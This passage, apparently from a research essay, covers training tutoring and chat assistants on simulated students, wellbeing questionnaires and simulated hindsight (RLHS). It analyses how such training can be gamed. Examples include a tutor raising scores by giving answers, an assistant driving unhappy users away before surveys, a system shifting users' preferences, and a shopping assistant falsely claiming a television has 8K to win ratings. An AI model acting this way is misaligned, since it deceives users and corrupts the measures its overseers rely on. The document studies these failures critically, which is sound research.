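*StudentSim* (2026) uses a more direct measure in chess. The tutor comments on a position, a simulated student reads the comment and chooses a new move, and the quality of that move is the reward. The researchers compared three tutors that began from the same model: one without reinforcement learning, one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and one trained with a simulator that had learned from real students' behaviour. Competitive chess players then rated the tutors' advice without knowing which tutor had written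 it.

The tutor trained with the specialised simulator did best overall. The one trained with GPT-5.4 was less accurate than the tutor with no reinforcement learning, because it made more severe factual errors. A likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 could find a good move despite bad advice, so the reward did not penalise the errors. A weaker human player might have followed the advice and lost the game. The experiment shows that the choice of simulated student matters a great deal. However, players rated the advice itself, and the experiment did not test whether people who receive it play better weeks later.

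A developer can return a simulated student to the same point and try a different hint, much as saved states allow in software training. The results also arrive in seconds, so training doesn't have to wait for the end of term. Researchers have tried a similar substitution for consumer advice, using a model to predict how the user's choice will turn out.

A tutor trained on simulated students can learn only from the effects that the simulation includes. A simulated student that reads a hint and immediately tries again has no time to forget. It also has no homework deadline that would tempt it to copy answers, and copying was the main problem in the Turkish experiment. If the reward is the quality of the next attempt, the tutor could increase it by giving the answer, unless the training prevents this. GPT Base raised practice scores in much the same way.

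Making the simulation more realistic is difficult because developers usually have records of what students said but few of what they knew a month later. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes how to train a simulator on real conversations by having it predict the student's next message. A simulator could predict these messages well, including students' mistakes and hesitation, and still be wrong about which explanations lead to lasting learning. To correct that, a developer would need to give real students randomly chosen explanations, test them later and fit the simulator to the results.

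### Why tests are easier to learn from than wellbeing

Teachers broadly agree on what a question about fractions should measure, but people disagree about what wellbeing is. Tutoring also has a shorter causal path. An exercise changes a skill, the skill changes the answer to a question, and fewer outside influences affect that answer than affect a person's mood over a month.

A developer can also match each part of a test to the teaching that should have affected it, as Bastani and colleagues did when they linked exam questions to practice problems. A low score on fractions is then weak evidence about the lesson on probability. A wellbeing questionnaire can have separate questions on sleep, worry and friendship, but one conversation may affect all three.

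Forgetting remains a problem even with a good test. Basic Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that a student who has learned a skill never loses it. If students had a 1% chance of losing a skill each day without practice, an estimated 79% chance of having it today would fall to 43% after sixty days. In 1972, the psychologist Richard Atkinson addressed this problem in a program for teaching German vocabulary. The program distinguished words a student had learned temporarily from those learned permanently, and only the permanent ones counted towards the goal, as measured by a delayed test. Training a tutor on tests at the end of each lesson would not reward it for making that distinction.

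Transfer, the use of a skill in an unfamiliar situation, is harder to measure because there are many situations to choose from. The Turkish exam questions were deliberately similar to the exercises. The Taipei exam was a somewhat broader test, since students who had practised with a code editor and a chatbot had to work on paper. Neither exam measured whether students could use what they had learned in another subject or a job.

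The average test score can also rise because weaker students drop out before the test. In Taipei, dropout did not differ significantly between the two groups, so it probably doesn't explain the result. But a policy trained on the average exam score could learn to discourage students who were likely to lower it. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* evaluates a system on learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together.

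Finally, a tutor that learns from test scores may spend all its time on the questions most likely to appear on the test. The risk is greater if the reward is the tutor's own estimate of what the student knows. In the fractions example, two correct answers in a row raise the estimate from 40% to 95%, a common threshold for treating a skill as learned. That calculation uses a 20% chance of guessing correctly, but the chance on a true-or-false question is 50%. A tutor rewarded for reaching the threshold could learn to ask two true-or-false questions and move on. A quarter of the students who knew nothing about fractions would then pass by guessing.

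## Chatbots and wellbeing: how large the measurable effect is

Researchers measure wellbeing with questionnaires about mood, anxiety, loneliness and life satisfaction, because a chat assistant has no equivalent of the fractions exam. A developer who wants to train on the answers first needs to know how much an assistant's behaviour changes them. Since 2025, several groups have tested this in randomised trials lasting from a few days to six weeks.

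### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

One of the most precise estimates comes from a UK study by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one of five versions of a chatbot and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged in warmth from one that was formal and distant to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a friendship.

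The researchers made these versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, as it wrote. Adding the whole vector gave the warmest version, adding half gave a milder one, and subtracting it made the model cold. Strongly steered models barely changed when simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation. Their warmth shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models with only written instructions.

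After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more than they had at first. HeartSteps users tired of prompts in a similar way. People found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout. The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more right after a conversation, but this benefit also faded.

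Before and after the four weeks, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The difference in emotional health between people using warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.05. For social health it was 0.04 SD, with an interval from -0.02 to 0.10.

This null result is more informative than most because its interval is narrow. Making a chatbot very warm instead of very cold probably changes users' average emotional health by no more than 0.05 SD in either direction over a month of short daily chats. Two successive releases of a commercial assistant may well differ less than these versions did. But the result is weak evidence about people who choose to talk to a chatbot for hours a day, or about effects after a year.

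The topic had a slightly clearer effect. Kirk's team also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal problems or UK policy, and after a month the personal-problems group's emotional health was 0.06 SD lower than the policy group's. Compared with people who talked to the chatbot only once, the policy group felt better and the personal-problems group felt about the same. This suggests that the personal conversations did no harm but took the place of something more beneficial, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

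### Advice, voice and flattery

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied much less chatbot use. Its 2,302 participants each had one 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eight groups got advice on health, work or relationships from versions of the model with different instructions, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Right after the conversation, wellbeing was lower in the advice groups than in the control group. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, but their wellbeing was no different from the control group's.

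That comparison is less precise than Kirk's. If the nine groups were about equal in size, the control group had roughly 250 people, and a simple comparison with everyone else could reliably detect only effects of about 0.19 SD or larger. Using the questionnaires from before the conversation makes smaller effects detectable, but the trial could still have missed an effect of 0.05 SD. The trial does show that people can act on advice without feeling measurably different weeks later. A reward for getting users to follow advice would therefore be a doubtful surrogate for wellbeing.

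For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. The two voice groups ended slightly less lonely than the text group, by at most about 0.05 SD. This difference is hard to interpret because the analysis held daily use constant, although people with the expressive voice talked for about 40% longer than people who typed. Loneliness fell slightly in all groups, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

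People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the study. But they chose how long to use it, and people may talk to a chatbot for longer because they are having a bad month. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that, among about 2,000 users of the company's assistant, Claude, wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used it. This is also a correlation, but it is another reason not to treat time in the app as a measure of harm or benefit.

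Narrower questions can reveal larger effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. One group had no chatbot, and the others discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot twelve times. The chatbot was either sycophantic (it agreed with and affirmed the user whether or not this was warranted), neutral, or challenging. People with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one, by 0.20 SD. The two groups did not differ in general mood or wellbeing.

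The 0.20 SD effect is probably larger than three weeks of ordinary use would produce. The researchers chose dilemmas where uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and they had planned social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. Still, when 500 other people tried all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, which had left users less satisfied with the people around them.

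### Chatbots compared with something else

A developer choosing between two policies needs to know how one chatbot's effect on wellbeing differs from another's. Trials that compare a chatbot with no chatbot don't measure this difference, and some of them find larger effects.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, whose members also met others in person more often. Some described asking friends or colleagues questions that they would normally have put to ChatGPT. Emotional state and broader wellbeing did not detectably change. Participants knew which group they were in, so their expectations may explain part of the effect.

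Two smaller trials tested chatbots as companions. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day with either the companion chatbot Replika or word games. After three weeks, they found no significant overall difference in loneliness or social health. With about 90 people per group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects above 0.4 SD. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while a supportive chatbot helped no more than writing a one-sentence journal entry each day.

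The most encouraging results come from chatbots built to improve wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks students how they feel and suggests activities such as taking a walk or complimenting a friend. Half of 486 American students got the app, and the rest went on a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings (by 0.33 standard deviations) and somewhat less loneliness. Depression, anxiety and stress did not detectably change.

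This is promising evidence that a chatbot can do more than the warm and cold versions did, but 0.33 SD probably overestimates the chatbot's own contribution. Students with a new app may expect to feel better, while those on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. The app also included exercises, badges and weekly reports. Two of the researchers work for its maker, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises another waiting-list trial, in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with clinical problems. People with severe symptoms have more room to improve than the average user of a general assistant.

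### How many people it takes

Suppose a change to a general assistant raises wellbeing by 0.05 SD over a month. This assumption is generous, because 0.05 SD is the outer edge of the interval in the British trial. Detecting the change would take about 6,300 people per group, using the sample-size rule with its unrounded constant of 15.7.

A questionnaire at the start reduces that number, because people who start lonely mostly end lonely, and an analyst can subtract the part of each final score that the first score predicts. If the two scores have a correlation of $r$, the rule becomes:

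$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,(1-r^2)}{d^2}\ \text{per group}$$

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, each extra point of loneliness at the start went with 0.88 extra points at the end. If the scores were equally spread out both times, the correlation was also 0.88, and only 23% of the variance in the final scores remains after subtracting what the starting scores predict. The British trial suggests a similar figure. About 800 people used a warm version of the chatbot and 800 a cold one. Without adjustment, groups of that size would give a confidence interval of roughly ±0.10 SD for the difference between them. The actual interval was half as wide, so about a quarter of the variance was left.

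| Effect in SD | Example | People per group | With a first questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Flourish and a waiting list (Cachia and colleagues) | 144 | 36 |
| 0.10 | Two weeks without AI (Zhao and colleagues) | 1,570 | 390 |
| 0.05 | Largest effect in the interval for warmth (Kirk and colleagues) | 6,300 | 1,600 |
| 0.005 | A tenth of that | 630,000 | 160,000 |
| 0.00025 | One reply out of 200 | 250 million | 63 million |

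The last row spreads the 0.05 SD evenly over the 200 replies a person gets in a month. Detecting one reply's share would require 250 million people per group, all in comparable situations when they got that reply.

Most trials are designed to detect effects much larger than 0.05 SD. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day Google DeepMind trial of personalised advice with 992 participants, was designed to detect effects of 0.30 SD or more. That was a sensible target for attitudes towards the chatbot, but a trial of that size would usually miss a 0.05 SD change in wellbeing.

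### Pooling many replies

The figure of 250 million overstates the difficulty of training, because the policy-gradient update combines evidence from similar replies instead of evaluating each one separately. Learning the effect of one habit, such as asking a question before giving advice, still takes about 200 times as many people as comparing whole policies, which is the same factor calculated for the monthly questionnaire.

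If the effect is 0.05 SD, comparing policies takes 12,600 people in total, so learning from individual replies takes about 2.5 million. That falls to about 630,000 if people also fill in a questionnaire at the start. A service with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many, and the same answers could be used to study other habits that vary independently.

The number of people needed therefore doesn't by itself rule out using wellbeing scores to reward replies. But a language model has a huge number of habits, and most of them probably affect wellbeing by far less than 0.05 SD, so detecting their effects would take far more people. Training can tolerate errors in single updates if they cancel out over many updates, but monthly questionnaires allow only a few updates.

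A better use of the same users is to give each one a random combination of chatbot habits and keep it fixed for the month. Kirk's team varied warmth, topic and memory independently in one trial, and Luettgau and colleagues did the same with three features of the advice, so each participant counted towards several comparisons. A service could test twenty habits this way, assigning each habit to half of all users. With a million people in each half and an answer from everyone, it could detect an effect of about 0.004 SD for each habit, provided that the effects roughly add up. If none of the habits mattered, about one of the twenty would still look significant by chance.

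A large service can therefore use wellbeing scores to choose between finished assistants, or among a few dozen design options specified in advance. To reward individual replies, it would need an intermediate measure that responds more strongly to each reply, and that measure would carry all the risks of a surrogate.

An effect of 0.004 SD is also tiny, equal to 0.08 points on a 100-point questionnaire with an SD of 20 points. At that level of precision, small faults in the questionnaire matter more than the number of people who answer it.

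### Unreliable and missing answers

Wellbeing questionnaires are fairly reliable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use the companion app Character.AI, combined six questions on life satisfaction, feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Their internal consistency was 0.88, so roughly 88% of the variation in the total came from what the questions have in common and 12% from features specific to individual questions. A comparison therefore needs about 14% more people than it would with perfectly consistent questions.

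A pop-up with only one of the six questions would have a reliability of about 0.55, by the standard formula for shortening a questionnaire, so a service would need 1.6 times as many people as with all six. Measurement error also matters more after an analyst has subtracted each person's first score. If 25% of the original variance remains and measurement error accounts for 12 of those 25 percentage points, it makes up about half of the remaining noise. Internal consistency does not detect errors that shift all the answers together, such as those caused by a bad night's sleep before the survey.

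Missing answers are a more serious problem, because adding more users doesn't fix it. People who skip the last questionnaire may have lost interest in the app, made new friends or become too unhappy to bother. Paid trials lose few people over a few weeks. About 90% of the people who started the British trial completed it, and Luettgau's team heard back from about 95%. A service can't expect such high rates when surveying its ordinary users. On the Google platform, only about 2% of users responded when asked to rate items.

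Losing participants distorts results most when the loss differs between groups. Two weeks after Zhao's trial ended, 76% of the people who had given up AI for two weeks answered a further survey, compared with 66% of the control group. The difference in loneliness had grown from 0.10 to 0.16 SD. That may be a real lasting effect, but the people who answered no longer made up two complete random groups. In the trial of sycophantic chatbots, about 16% of people in the chatbot groups dropped out, at similar rates in each group. The analysis handled their missing answers by assuming that recorded information, such as earlier answers, accounts for who drops out. That assumption fails if people leave because of a bad week that they never reported.

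A small difference in who answers a questionnaire can look like a benefit. Suppose half of a service's users are doing well and average 70 points for wellbeing, while the other half are struggling and average 50. A new policy changes nobody's wellbeing but slightly annoys the struggling users. Under the old policy, 40% of each half answer the questionnaire. Under the new one, 40% of those doing well and 38% of those struggling answer. The average score rises from 60 to 60.26, a false gain of 0.013 SD if the SD is 20 points. With a million users under each policy, that gain would be highly statistically significant. An assistant trained on the average score could learn to make unhappy users leave before the questionnaire arrives, just as a tutor trained on average exam scores could learn to drive away weak students before the exam.

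### Averages that hide harm to a few

Even with complete answers, an average can improve while some people get much worse. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that emotional conversations are rare on ChatGPT and that, even among heavy users of its voice mode, a small group accounts for most of the intensely emotional use. OpenAI and MIT warn that effects on this group may not show up in platform-wide averages.

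Suppose a new policy makes 1% of users worse off by 0.5 SD, a substantial harm, and makes everyone else better off by 0.01 SD. Average wellbeing rises by 0.005 SD. A developer with enough users to detect that rise would count the policy as an improvement.

If the developer knows beforehand who belongs to the 1%, it can compare only those people and needs about 63 per group. Past use might identify them, but not always. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of flattery were not concentrated in people with few social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. A developer who searches hundreds of subgroups after the results are in will also, by chance, find some that seem harmed.

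Kirk's team tracked how much each participant liked the chatbot over the month and how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended. For 23% of people, the sadness grew while the liking fell, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. Giving people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or about one for every 11 among those who also discussed personal problems. The classification is based on a few short ratings and is not a diagnosis, but it differed between warm and cold chatbots even though average emotional health did not.

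### Models replaced before the answers arrive

Published trials tend to test models that are already out of date. In a 2025 paper, Luettgau's team used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Ibrahim's team ran their experiments between January and April 2026 with a version from November 2024. Newer models can behave differently. Kirk's team scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much they tried to befriend the user, and the average rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

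A developer's own tests have the same problem on a shorter timescale. Suppose a company enrols users over two weeks, gives each one a new model for a month and sends the questionnaire two weeks after that. The last answers arrive eight weeks after enrolment begins. If the company releases a new model every two months, it learns how each model affected people just as it releases the next one.

A developer could keep the old model running for the test group, but those users would miss two months of improvements, and the result would still be about the old model. Lessons about broad habits are more likely to carry over to a new model. If asking a question before giving advice helps people with one model, it may well help with the next, and a smaller test can check this. Credit assigned to individual replies carries over less well, because a new model may write different replies and get different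 reactions to them.

Users also change over time. Akbulut's team found that several changes in how people saw the chatbot, including how close they felt to it, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. A score from a user's first month may therefore not predict well how the same reply would affect them in their tenth month.

### When the system changes what people want

All of these calculations rely on a questionnaire score meaning the same thing over time. But an assistant that talks to someone every day may change what they want from life, or how good a life has to be before they give it eight out of ten. Their score can then rise or fall even though little else has changed.

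The trial of sycophantic chatbots may contain an example. People who used the flattering version became less satisfied with their social lives, although they spent as much time with others as before. Ibrahim's team think the chatbot raised people's standards by making them feel understood with no effort, so that friends and relatives compared badly. In the British trial, people who used warm versions became about 6 points out of 100 more interested in AI companionship, and moved 14 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool.

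Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem formally. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. They instead treat a person's current preferences as part of the situation, which the system's actions can alter. If $w_t$ stands for what the person wants at time $t$, and $R_{w}$ for the reward as someone with those wants would judge it, there are at least three ways to add up the same $H$ days:

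$$\sum_{t} R_{w_0}(s_t,a_t) \qquad \sum_{t} R_{w_t}(s_t,a_t) \qquad \sum_{t} R_{w_H}(s_t,a_t)$$

The first sum uses the person's original preferences throughout, the second uses whatever they prefer on each day, and the third uses the preferences they end up with.

Suppose someone can spend each of 30 evenings with friends or with a companion chatbot. At first they rate an evening with friends 7 points and an evening with the chatbot 5. Evenings with friends don't change these preferences, but after ten evenings with the chatbot, they rate an evening with it 9.

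| Whose preferences count | 30 evenings with friends | 30 evenings with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at the start | 210 | 150 |
| The person's on each evening | 210 | 230 |
| The person's at the end | 210 | 270 |

A questionnaire that asks people to look back over the month comes closest to the last row, where the chatbot's lead is largest. Training on the answers would reward a system for changing the person early, since every later evening would then score higher. Carroll's team show that a short horizon can remove some of this incentive, because the system gets no reward for effects that appear after the horizon ends. Lengthening the horizon to capture real long-term benefits also restores the incentive to manipulate.

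Using the person's original preferences avoids that reward but also blocks changes they would welcome. Someone who hates exercise may come to enjoy it and be glad that an app persuaded them, and psychotherapy often aims to change how people judge themselves. Carroll's team compare eight possible objectives, including the three above, and conclude that each one either allows influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be very useful. One cautious objective permits only policies that the person would prefer to inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have, which would rule out nearly all useful advice.

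The British trial suggests that an assistant too weak to improve people's wellbeing could still manipulate their wellbeing scores. Over a month of conversations, the researchers found clear changes in how participants saw the chatbot and how much they wanted AI companionship, but no change in their emotional health. Training that rewards higher wellbeing scores could therefore produce these changes in attitude long before it improved people's lives.

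Developers can partly protect themselves by also measuring things that depend less on a person's standards. Zhao's team asked people every day how many social interactions they had and how long they spent on them. These measures are harder to raise by changing a user's mind. But someone still has to decide that more time with other people is better, and a user who has come to prefer the chatbot may disagree.

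## Simulated hindsight: training on regret before it happens

A developer who can't wait for real follow-ups could train on forecasts of them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tried this with chatbots that advise customers. In ordinary training on feedback, an evaluator compares two conversations, and training makes the assistant's replies more like those in the preferred one. In RLHS, the customer makes a decision after each conversation, and a language model simulates what follows from it. The evaluator sees the simulated outcome before choosing between the conversations.

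The timing matters because an immediate rating is partly a forecast. Someone who has just bought a television on a chatbot's advice doesn't yet know whether it will suit them, so they rate how well they expect it to. Most of what they know about the television came from the chatbot. Training on such ratings rewards replies that raise expectations, whether or not the replies are true.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

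Let $s$ be the state of the world after the conversation, including facts the customer can't see, such as the television's true resolution. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind, meaning what they now know and believe. $EU(s,z)$ is the total benefit the customer can expect over the horizon if the world is in state $s$ and they act as someone with state of mind $z$ would. Liang and colleagues define two values:

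$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The foresight and hindsight values average the same benefit over possible states of the world. They differ in where the probabilities come from, which is the customer's beliefs, $b$, for foresight and a separate forecasting model, $P^W$, for hindsight. The paper calls this model a world model.

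The assistant's words change $z$ and therefore $b$, but they can't change $P^W$ if the forecasting model never sees the conversation. The customer's state of mind still affects the hindsight value, because it determines what they buy. So the assistant can raise the hindsight value only by leading the customer to a decision that the forecasting model expects to turn out well. False hopes about a bad decision raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value.

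### One television under both schemes

In one of the paper's example conversations, a customer needs 8K resolution and wants the cheapest television that has it. Only the chatbot can see the prices and features of the three televisions. A costs $1,860 and has 8K. B costs $1,010 and has no listed resolution. C costs $1,438 and has 8K.

The assistant trained on immediate ratings correctly said that A and C had 8K, but recommended B as the most affordable option with 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained on simulated hindsight recommended C, which the customer bought.

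Liang and colleagues score each decision with a measure they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If B lacks 8K, buying B scores −1, C scores 1, and A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

Suppose an evaluator compares the two conversations immediately and is 95% sure that B has 8K, because the chatbot said so. If B does have it, B scores 1 and C scores only 1,010/1,438, or 0.70. The evaluator's expected scores are:

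$$B:\; 0.95\times 1 + 0.05\times(-1) = 0.90 \qquad\qquad C:\; 0.95\times 0.70 + 0.05\times 1 \approx 0.72$$

The evaluator rates the conversation with the false claim higher, so training makes such claims more likely. With simulated hindsight, the evaluator is first shown that B lacks 8K. The scores are then −1 for B and 1 for C, so training favours the honest reply.

### What the argument needs

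Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the forecasting model makes mistakes, because the mistakes don't depend on what the assistant says. That independence removes the reward for raising hopes, but the forecast must also rank the customer's options correctly. Suppose the forecasting model had no access to the product table and wrongly gave B a 90% chance of having 8K. B would then score 0.80 and C 0.73, so training would again favour selling B, and falsely claiming that B has 8K is a good way to sell it. Any probability above 87% would have this effect.

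The argument depends on three further assumptions. The simulated customer must make the decisions a real one would. The conversation must not change what the customer wants, since the formulas use one fixed set of preferences to score every outcome. And the simulation must run long enough to include the important consequences.

The paper gives a bound for the last of these. If the simulation stops after $N$ steps, the estimated difference between two policies is within the following distance of the true one:

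$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step. If each day's benefit lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9 per day, a simulation with $N = 30$ is off by at most 0.38 on a total of up to 10. With a factor of 0.99, the error could be as large as 73 on a total of up to 100, so a month of simulation is enough only if later months are heavily discounted.

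### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about products, restaurants and online courses. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In each conversation, the customer had three options, each with a price and eight features listed as present, absent or unspecified. The assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged the conversations.

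For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, plus a separate test set of 1,200 examples. They trained the assistants mainly with PPO, a policy-gradient method that used a reward model fitted to the comparisons, and DPO, which adjusted the assistant directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The shopping results for Llama-2-7B were as follows, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

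| Evaluator's information | Training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Conversation only | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated outcome as well | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Simulated outcome as well | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Satisfaction rose and true utility fell during training on immediate ratings, whereas both rose during training on simulated hindsight. Since no decision can score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of simulated customers bought something without the feature they required, yet satisfaction was near the top of the scale. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern for restaurants and courses.

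Satisfaction ended much lower under simulated hindsight than under immediate ratings. A company that judged its assistants by satisfaction alone would therefore have chosen the one trained on immediate ratings, which misled its customers.

The researchers also replaced the 70B simulator with the assistant's own, much weaker model. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. This is encouraging, but predicting whether a television has a feature is easy when a table lists its features.

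In these results, the evaluator learned only about the product the customer had bought, which the paper calls partial hindsight. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained on partial hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and got what they needed. Neither the customer nor the evaluator had any reason to object, because neither learned that the $770 model also had adjustable racks. The true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, because a cheaper suitable model existed. The researchers also tested oracle hindsight, which reveals the features of every option, but real customers rarely learn that much.

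### Regret among real participants

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. One version was trained on immediate ratings and the other on partial hindsight. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

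| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings very slightly favoured the worse assistant. The second ratings differed by about 0.8 SD, which by Lehr's rule can be detected with 26 people per group. Asking at a better time can therefore help far more than enlarging the sample.

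This is good evidence that simulated hindsight can produce an assistant that serves real people better, at least on this kind of task. But the participants were acting out a requirement the researchers had assigned, the televisions they returned were imaginary, and most finished the whole study in about five minutes. The study doesn't show whether the method reduces the regret people feel about their own choices weeks later.

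A second study tested whether the simulated evaluator judged as people do. Its preference matched the majority of 30 participants in all ten scenarios, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and an evaluator that agreed with people only 75% of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 tries.

Regret also needs care as a training target. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing further and had nothing to return, so an assistant rewarded only for a low return rate could learn to talk every customer out of buying. Liang and colleagues avoid this by training on comparisons of whole conversations.

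### Effects outside shopping

Training on shopping conversations also changed how Llama-3-8B behaved outside shopping. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, its average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on simulated hindsight. It refused 62% of requests for private information before training, 58% after immediate ratings and 71% after simulated hindsight.

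Sycophancy changed much less. The measure of how far the model's answers shifted with the user's stated preferences fell from 68.5% to 66.7% under simulated hindsight and rose to 70.0% under immediate ratings. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, another test of whether models can recognise false statements, simulated hindsight raised accuracy only from 0.57 to 0.58, while immediate ratings lowered it to 0.50. The model seems to have learned a modest general habit of not claiming more than it knows. That habit would be useful when an assistant talks about people's lives, but it doesn't show that the assistant can predict what will make them happier.

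### Wellbeing has no product table

The simulator only has to look up the answer for a television, but nobody has a table of how each choice would turn out for a lonely person deciding whether to move back to their home town.

Liang and colleagues also assume that a conversation affects the outcome only through what the user then does. This is reasonable for televisions, since no reply can change a screen's resolution, but not for wellbeing. A reply can itself comfort, shame or flatter someone, and their mood is part of the outcome. A simulator that isn't given the conversation misses these effects. If it is given the conversation, the assistant's words can influence the forecast again, and a confident promise that a breathing exercise will cure insomnia might raise the forecast as easily as it persuades the user. A developer could give the simulator only the user's decision, such as phoning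 a friend, but the forecast would then omit the conversation's direct effects.

Simulation has the same advantages here as it does for modeling students. Results come quickly, and a developer can rerun the same simulated person's month with one reply changed, which removes most of the noise and makes credit assignment much easier.

But running the simulation more often can't correct the simulator's errors. Suppose the true effects of the possible replies on wellbeing have an SD of 0.001 and the simulator's errors have an SD of 0.01, both in units of the SD of wellbeing across people. If training selects the replies with the highest simulated scores, on average only about 1% of their apparent advantage will be real.

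### How accurate are simulated effects?

The most relevant test so far is about climate change rather than wellbeing. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 interventions. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions trained on real answers. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the error of the regressions.

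On a wellbeing questionnaire with an SD of 20 points, an error of 9 points would be 0.45 SD, nine times the largest effect of chatbot warmth consistent with the British trial. Errors that affect two replies equally would cancel out when a developer compares the replies, so ranking replies may be easier than predicting the size of their effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports proposals to use simulations mainly to find the best of several interventions, because language models tend to overestimate effects.

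A simulator that sounds realistic isn't necessarily better at this. When Li and Ji chose the instructions that made individual answers most accurate, the errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The simulated people also acted on their opinions too consistently. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in one model's simulation. A simulator with the same fault would show users following through on good advice far more often than they do.

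*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) found that models predicted life satisfaction least accurately for the least satisfied people. It compared four models' predictions with the life satisfaction of 64,000 people. On average, the models were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression. Both studies used small or older models, so today's best may do better.

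### Errors that training can exploit

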